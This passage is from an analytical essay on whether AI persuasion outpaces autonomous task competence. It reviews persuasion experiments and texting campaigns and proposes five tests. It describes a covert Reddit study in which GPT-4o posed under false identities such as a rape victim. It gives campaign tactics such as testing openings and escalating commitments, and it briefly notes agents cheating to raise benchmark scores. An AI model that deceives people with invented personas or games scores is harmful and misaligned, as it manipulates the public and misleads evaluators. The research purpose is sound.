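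The estimate is reasonable, but it partly measures how much people use AI. A salesperson has a product, a list of customers and an employer who expects results. Few people have given AI the same things and left it to sell. AI's small effect on the world could therefore come from lack of use as well as lack of skill, and Linch acknowledges being uncertain. Linch also suspects that experiments understate what the models could do, because researchers face practical and ethical limits that a dishonest campaign would ignore.

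Researchers in Zurich had GPT-4o reply to people on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum from anonymous accounts, without telling them that they were talking to AI. According to Linch, it ranked at the 98th percentile of real users for changing minds, well above its result when OpenAI's paid graders judged similar arguments. Some of the accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. The researchers dropped the study after a backlash.

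The posters on ChangeMyView held their own opinions and nobody paid them to read the replies, so the result is good evidence that AI can change minds outside a laboratory. But they had asked for arguments, so the AI did not have to find an audience or get its attention. The two percentiles also measure different things, since OpenAI's is for single replies and the Reddit figure compares a persuader's record with other users' records. If most users succeed about equally often, someone who does slightly better can rank very high. The false identities may also have helped, an advantage that an honest human user would not have had.

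### Getting people to act

Campaigns usually want people to act, and agreement is useful only if it leads to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, some participants talked for about seven minutes with a model that argued for a petition on a subject such as electoral reform or the treatment of pigs, while a control group talked to AI about something neutral, such as recycling. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address on another page and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind the petition.

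The conversations raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave the organisation 8 pence more from a bonus they could have kept. These are large effects for a short chat, and they show that AI can change what people do as well as how they answer a questionnaire. Neither experiment included a human persuader, though, so a person who asked politely might have collected as many signatures.

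Different strategies apparently work best for changing people's attitudes and for getting them to sign. In the second experiment, telling the model to give facts about the issue was the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes but the worst for getting signatures, adding 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures added 23.7 points by letting the model combine all the strategies, including helping people plan when to act and asking for gradually larger commitments.

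Hackenburg and colleagues also found no significant correlation between a condition's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing (0.05 across the 15 conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across the eight in the second). But there are too few conditions to rule out a fairly strong link. If we treat the conditions as independent, the 95% intervals run from about −0.5 to 0.5 and from −0.6 to 0.8. The reversal in the factual strategy's ranking is more convincing than these correlations.

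This weakens attitude shift as a measure of practical influence. The contest's main experiments told AI to put information first and scored it on agreement. A high score might be weak evidence of whether AI could get people to join a protest march. The donation experiment is an exception, because it measured an action and AI still won.

The conversations changed attitudes mostly among people who did not already support the petition, but increased signing mostly among those who did. A campaign that wants action should therefore find people who already agree and ask them. This depends more on good lists and timing than on good arguments, and an agent might do this kind of work.

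### Agents that have to win people over

In the text campaigns, people still did most of that work. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that a person writes and sends the first text in almost all cases, and the AI takes over only when somebody replies. In Wisconsin, Defend Our Courts chose whom to contact. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* quotes a co-founder of Convos saying that anyone who gets a text can reply with questions at any time during the rest of the campaign. That makes a long relationship possible, but only if the voter keeps it going. These campaigns used AI for a short task within a project that people ran, so their results provide little evidence of what an agent could do if it ran the whole project.

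One thing such an agent could do is to test different openings. Suppose that one opening gets a 1.7% reply rate and another 2.2%. Using *n* for the number of people who get each opening, a 95% interval for the difference just excludes zero when

1.96 × √((0.017 × 0.983 + 0.022 × 0.978) ÷ *n*) = 0.005

which gives *n* ≈ 5,900. The Wisconsin campaign texted enough people to run more than 90 such comparisons. Switching to the better opening would increase the campaign's influence by 29%, as much as raising the effect of every conversation from 12.9 points to 16.7, if the extra people who replied were as open to persuasion as the rest.

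A program can count replies without asking anyone what they believe, so getting people to reply is a checkable task even if changing their minds is not. An agent could practise getting replies much as it practises coding. This is a reason to think that training on checkable tasks could improve persuasion more in the field than in the laboratory.

The gains might not last if everyone used the same method. Jessica Alter, whose organisation helps Democrats with digital marketing, told NPR that political texts worked until campaigns sent too many. A woman in Cleveland said she sometimes got five a day. Agents that made texting cheaper would probably lead campaigns to send even more, and each campaign's reply rate would fall. California and North Dakota also require campaigns to say in the first message if the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant, which may put some people off.

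It is also unclear how much an agent would gain by staying in touch with someone for weeks. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, found that the effect of one short article or video clip can last for up to a week. They could not establish whether the effects of repeated exposures add up, because detecting this would take an unrealistic number of participants. If they do, an agent could make up for the fading seen in the contest by following up, but otherwise follow-ups would mostly annoy people.

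General competence might also help an AI persuade people. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that benefits both sides and show them true evidence that it does. An AI that was better than people at finding such actions would be more persuasive than they are, without trickery. For example, an agent that understands a small firm's accounts could offer it a real saving, though the owner would still have to read the offer. The argument applies better to sales and negotiation than to opinions on the monarchy.

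If persuasion in the field is a long task, AI working alone may never have been better at it than at other autonomous work. The models of 2024 could argue well with someone who was already listening, but they lacked the autonomous competence to find that person or keep up a campaign. Persuasion's lead would then have existed only in conversations that somebody else had arranged, and better agents would improve at software and field persuasion together.

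But autonomous competence is not enough to get people's attention. Professionals ran the text campaigns, and about 99 in every 100 people still ignored them. Agents that only matched those professionals would be ignored just as often, though they would cost less. Agents would have a clearer advantage in work that people can do but campaigns can rarely afford, such as researching each of 100,000 voters and writing to each one only when there is something that person wants to know.

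## Evidence that would confirm or refute a reversal

AI reached skilled human level at typed persuasion before it reached that level at long tasks, and newer models can't change that order. But training on checkable tasks may be closing the gap, or it may be raising both abilities together. If persuasion includes winning over people who never agreed to talk, it is also unclear which ability will reach skilled human level first. Five tests would help answer these questions.

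### The same model before and after training

The argument for a reversal depends on the assumption that training on checkable tasks improves autonomous competence more than persuasion. A developer could test this by copying a model just before that training, training only one copy on checkable tasks, and then giving both copies the same preference training. Without that last step, the trained copy might persuade badly only because it had not been trained for conversation. The developer would randomly assign each listener to one copy to compare persuasion, and measure both copies' time horizons to compare autonomous competence.

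It would be evidence for a reversal if the trained copy could do much longer tasks but moved listeners no further than the untrained copy. If it also moved listeners several points further, the two abilities probably rise together. Even a one-point gain would matter, because it is more than a quarter of the 3.6-point gap between elite debaters and ordinary members of the public in the contest.

Detecting so small a difference takes thousands of people. The number needed for each copy is

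*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference to detect, and σ, the residual standard deviation, is the spread left in people's final ratings after adjusting for their starting opinions. The 1.96 comes from 5% significance, which limits false alarms to one in twenty when the copies are equal. The 0.84 comes from 80% power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. If σ is 15 points, detecting a 1-point difference takes 2 × 7.84 × 225 ≈ 3,500 people per copy. Detecting a half-point difference takes four times as many, about 14,000.

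Published results suggest that 15 points is too low. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points, with a 95% interval from 1.84 to 2.75. The interval's width implies a standard error of 0.23 points. If the study's roughly 91,000 conversations were split evenly among its eight instructions, each had about 11,400, and

σ = 0.23 ÷ √(2 ÷ 11,400) ≈ 17.5 points.

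The contest gives a higher σ. Removing the limits on the AI's speed and length added 4.2 points (interval 2.8 to 5.5). Those limits applied in 1,396 conversations. If about half of the 6,489 conversations with unlimited AI belonged to the same experiment, σ is about 21.5. This estimate is rougher because the analysis also allows for differences between persuaders and for repeat participants.

| Residual standard deviation | People per copy to detect 2 points | 1 point | Half a point |
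|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points (assumed) | 880 | 3,500 | 14,100 |
| 17.5 points (2025 study) | 1,200 | 4,800 | 19,200 |
| 21.5 points (contest) | 1,800 | 7,200 | 29,000 |

Failing to find a difference would not show that the copies were equal, as Dalmiere and colleagues point out about their own null result. To show that, researchers would have to choose a margin beforehand and find that the whole confidence interval for the difference lay inside it. With 3,500 people per copy and a standard deviation of 15 points, the interval extends 0.7 points either side of the estimate, so an estimated gain of 0.2 points would rule out a gain of 1 point.

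Their experiment has the most similar design, but it tested training in persuasion instead of training on checkable tasks, and only about 170 people read each version. By the formula, a study of that size with σ at 15 would reliably detect only differences of about 4.6 points or more, though averaging each person's ratings over ten issues made somewhat smaller differences detectable. Zhao and colleagues compared models with reasoning switched on and off, but they tested persuasion on other models, not on people.

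The leading developers could run this test most easily, because they can save a copy of a model at any stage. If each person took 20 minutes and earned £12 an hour, as listeners in the contest did, paying 7,000 people would cost £28,000. Outside researchers could use open models, and the 2025 study has already given identical chat training to open models with up to 405 billion parameters, but they would need enough computing power to train such a model on checkable tasks.

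### One old model in every wave

The second test would repeat one persuasion experiment with each new generation of models and include the same old model every time. If the newest models stayed within a point or two of the old one for several years while time horizons kept doubling, autonomous competence would be catching up with persuasion. If their lead over the old model kept growing, that would count against a reversal, especially if it grew as fast with stubborn listeners as with undecided ones.

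Chen and colleagues came closest by testing Grok 4 in both waves, but their experiment was too small to detect modest improvements. On the minimum wage, it had 80% power to detect a gain on Grok 4 between waves only if that gain was at least about 7 points, or 5 to 6 points after allowing for the shared placebo group, and no model gained that much.

Detecting a 1-point gain over the old model takes twice as many people per model as the first test, because chance affects four averages instead of two. With a standard deviation of 15, each wave needs about 7,000 people per model. Testing four new models and the old one would take about 35,000 people, a little under half the number in the 2025 study.

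Comparisons between studies that have no model in common can easily lead to too strong a conclusion. Chen and colleagues tested none of the models from an earlier study, but they conclude that recent gains in general ability have made models substantially more persuasive, partly because their models beat campaign advertisements and the earlier study's Claude 3.5 did not. The effect they quote for the minimum-wage advertisement was 9.7 points in the earlier study and 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the participants. An adjustment that large could easily hide a generation of progress or be mistaken for one.

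The old model should be one that researchers can keep on their own computers, because a company can change a model without changing its name. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points. A recorded advertisement would be a useful second fixed point, since nobody can update it. The UK AI Security Institute or the Yale researchers behind the benchmark could run this test, but they would need years of funding.

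### Equal experts, time and reliability

METR and the contest both compared AI with paid experts, but the contest's conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, whereas METR's longest tasks take a person more than a day. Persuasion's lead looks smaller when the tasks are of equal length. With the slope of 0.6 per doubling used earlier, METR's curve predicts that GPT-4o would complete about 29% of software tasks that take a person 14 minutes, and that Claude Opus 4.5, released while the contest was under way, would complete about 94%. By late 2025, agents may have been about as reliable as professionals on tasks as short as those conversations.

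The two also define success differently, since METR counts passes and the contest averaged changes of opinion. Persuasion could be scored by passes too, by counting how many listeners who began opposed end in support. In the contest, about half of the initially opposed listeners who talked with AI switched to support, close to METR's usual 50% standard, although some might have changed their minds anyway. The human experts usually failed, so METR's rule of timing only successful attempts would exclude most of their conversations.

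A fairer test would give experts and AI the same jobs and the same deadlines, ranging from 15 minutes to a month. Some jobs would be software projects and others would involve persuading particular people. Researchers would choose jobs that experts complete half the time, then repeat the test with jobs they complete 80% of the time. For each kind of job, they would look for the longest deadline at which AI still matched the experts. If AI matched experts on month-long software projects but did worse than them at persuasion when deadlines were longer than a few days, that would be evidence for a reversal. The opposite result would be evidence against it.

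Nobody has run the long persuasion half of this test, and paying experts would make it expensive. With success rates near 50%, the test would need about 390 listeners for the experts and another 390 for the AI to detect a difference of 10 percentage points. If a canvasser spoke to each of the experts' listeners for an hour a week over four weeks, at the contest's rate of £140 an hour, the canvassers alone would cost about £220,000. The UK AI Security Institute already studies both abilities, so it could run the whole test, perhaps with METR supplying the software tasks.

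### Projects that depend on other people

The fourth test would use projects that depend on dealing with other people, which METR's tasks mostly leave out. For example, an agent might have a month, a small budget, an email account and a phone line to get 30 shops in a town to join a recycling scheme. The score would be the number of shops still taking part three months later, so a persuasive conversation would count only if the shop joined and stayed.

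Researchers could test which ability limits the result by varying whether a person or an AI plans the project and whether a person or an AI talks to the shopkeepers. If AI planners working with human talkers did as well as all-human teams, but replacing the talkers with AI made results worse, autonomous competence would be ahead, which would favour a reversal. If AI talkers did well under human planners but AI planners kept failing, persuasion would still be ahead.

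Existing experiments test only parts of this. Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments measured attitudes and actions, including effort on a clicking task that raised money, but each person had only one conversation. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) compared OpenAI's reasoning model o3 with human persuaders. In the experiment closest to ordinary persuasion, o3 succeeded 66% of the time and people 45%. But o3, unlike people, could not persuade a "rational" program that responded only to information it lacked. Human listeners tolerated a lot of information that wasn't tailored to them, and it may even have helped persuade them. That might be enough in one conversation, but a shopkeeper would probably stop dealing with an agent within the month if it kept telling him things he already knew.

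The main practical difficulty is the number of projects needed. Shopkeepers in the same town talk to each other, so the results from 30 shops are not independent. If each project is scored as a success or a failure, detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 75% takes about 55 projects for each kind of team, or 220 for all four. A charity or retailer with hundreds of local branches could run that many, with a developer supplying the agents. Shorter projects of a few days would be a sensible start.

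### People who did not sign up

A field trial would take a list of people who had not volunteered and randomly assign each to be contacted by AI, by a professional or not at all. It would count results for everyone on the list, including those who ignored the message. If agents completed month-long projects alone before AI matched professionals in such trials, autonomous competence would have overtaken persuasion in the field. If AI matched the professionals first, persuasion would still be ahead, even outside conversations that researchers had arranged.

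The closest existing trial is *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), in which AI or human callers phoned borrowers who had missed a payment. AI was substantially less effective at getting them to pay. Having people take over after six days closed much of the gap, but a year later the borrowers first called by AI had still repaid 1% less of the original late payment and were more likely to miss later ones. The paper came out in March 2025, so the AI it tested was far behind today's. Still, the trial is more relevant to persuasion in the field than a survey is, because the borrowers had not volunteered to listen and repaying cost them money.

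A trial in Texas shows how to test persuasion on voters. According to Scimex's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*, Kousser and colleagues selected roughly 148,000 voters around Houston and assigned about half to receive videos, texts, advertisements and postcards about election safeguards. They measured turnout for everyone and trust for the about 6,400 who answered a survey. An AI trial could add a group that talks with an AI.

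A trial testing whether AI conversations raise turnout more than text messages do would have to be very large. Text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points in the 2018 midterms, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout but only slightly study finds*. If AI conversations doubled that effect and half of the voters would normally turn out, detecting the extra 0.25 points would take about 630,000 voters in each group. The Wisconsin campaign texted 1.1 million people, nearly enough for two such groups.

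A smaller trial could send everyone the same first text, then randomly assign those who reply to either AI or a human volunteer. At a reply rate of 1.7%, getting 3,500 people in each group would take about 410,000 texts. This would compare how well AI and volunteers persuade people who reply, but not how well they get replies. A full trial would also need to test different first messages.

Campaigns, charities and lenders already have the lists and software for such trials. But Javaid (2026) reports in *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that firms selling AI texting say their political clients don't want publicity. A partner at one firm said that candidates want to protect their "secret sauce" and that nobody knows how the public will react. So campaigns might run good trials and never publish them.

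### False signals

Several things could make a reversal appear when there isn't one, or hide a real one:

- A model that refuses to argue can look unpersuasive. Chen and colleagues checked for this and found no refusals in August and only one in November, when Claude discussed both sides instead. Other experiments should report the same figure.
- Listeners who already agree leave little room for improvement. In the 2025 study, the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people by 15.9 points overall but by 26.5 among those who began by disagreeing. Recruiting only people who disagree would make it easier to detect progress.
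- Cheating can raise an agent's score. METR uses software and people to flag suspicious attempts, and several reviewers then check them. A score without such checks is weak evidence that agents have caught up.
- An instruction may suit one model better than another, as it did with Claude and GPT-5. Researchers should find the best instruction for each model in advance, using separate listeners.
- Persuasion studies often appear long after the models they test. Chen and colleagues ran their first wave in August 2025 and finished their paper in March 2026. Time horizons would triple in those seven months if they doubled every 131 days. Comparing the latest persuasion paper with the latest agent score can therefore make persuasion look stuck when its models are merely older. METR has gaps too, and in May 2026 it had no time horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7.

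### Ethical and practical limits

Outsiders can't fully check the largest persuasion experiments because the researchers withhold most of the conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues published 24 example transcripts from the contest and enough data to reproduce their results, but a UK AI Security Institute policy prevents them from sharing the rest. The transcripts often contain personal data, and anyone who had them with a record of how much each listener's opinion changed could use them to train a persuasive model. That danger is real, since the 2025 study built its reward model from such conversations. But without the transcripts, other researchers can't count the claims again or look for a strategy that the original team missed. The institute could let outside researchers submit analysis software and receive only the totals.

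The first test carries a similar risk. If it showed that a particular kind of training made models much more persuasive, publishing the training details would help people who wanted to build such a model. Researchers could publish the size of the effect and keep those details private.

Field trials raise the harder question of consent, as in the secret experiment on Reddit's ChangeMyView. According to The Decoder, the Zurich researchers' AI accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months, and users acknowledged 137 times that the accounts had changed their view. According to 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*, the university ethics committee's assessment was only a recommendation, and the committee said it would adopt a stricter review process and coordinate with online communities before such studies.

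Telling people they are talking to AI would remove the worst of the deception and might not spoil the results. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. A label might still reduce the number of people who reply, so a trial should measure that separately. Researchers could also avoid elections and test a request most people would consider harmless, such as booking a free health check. A health service could run that trial with its own patient list and check its records to see who turned up.
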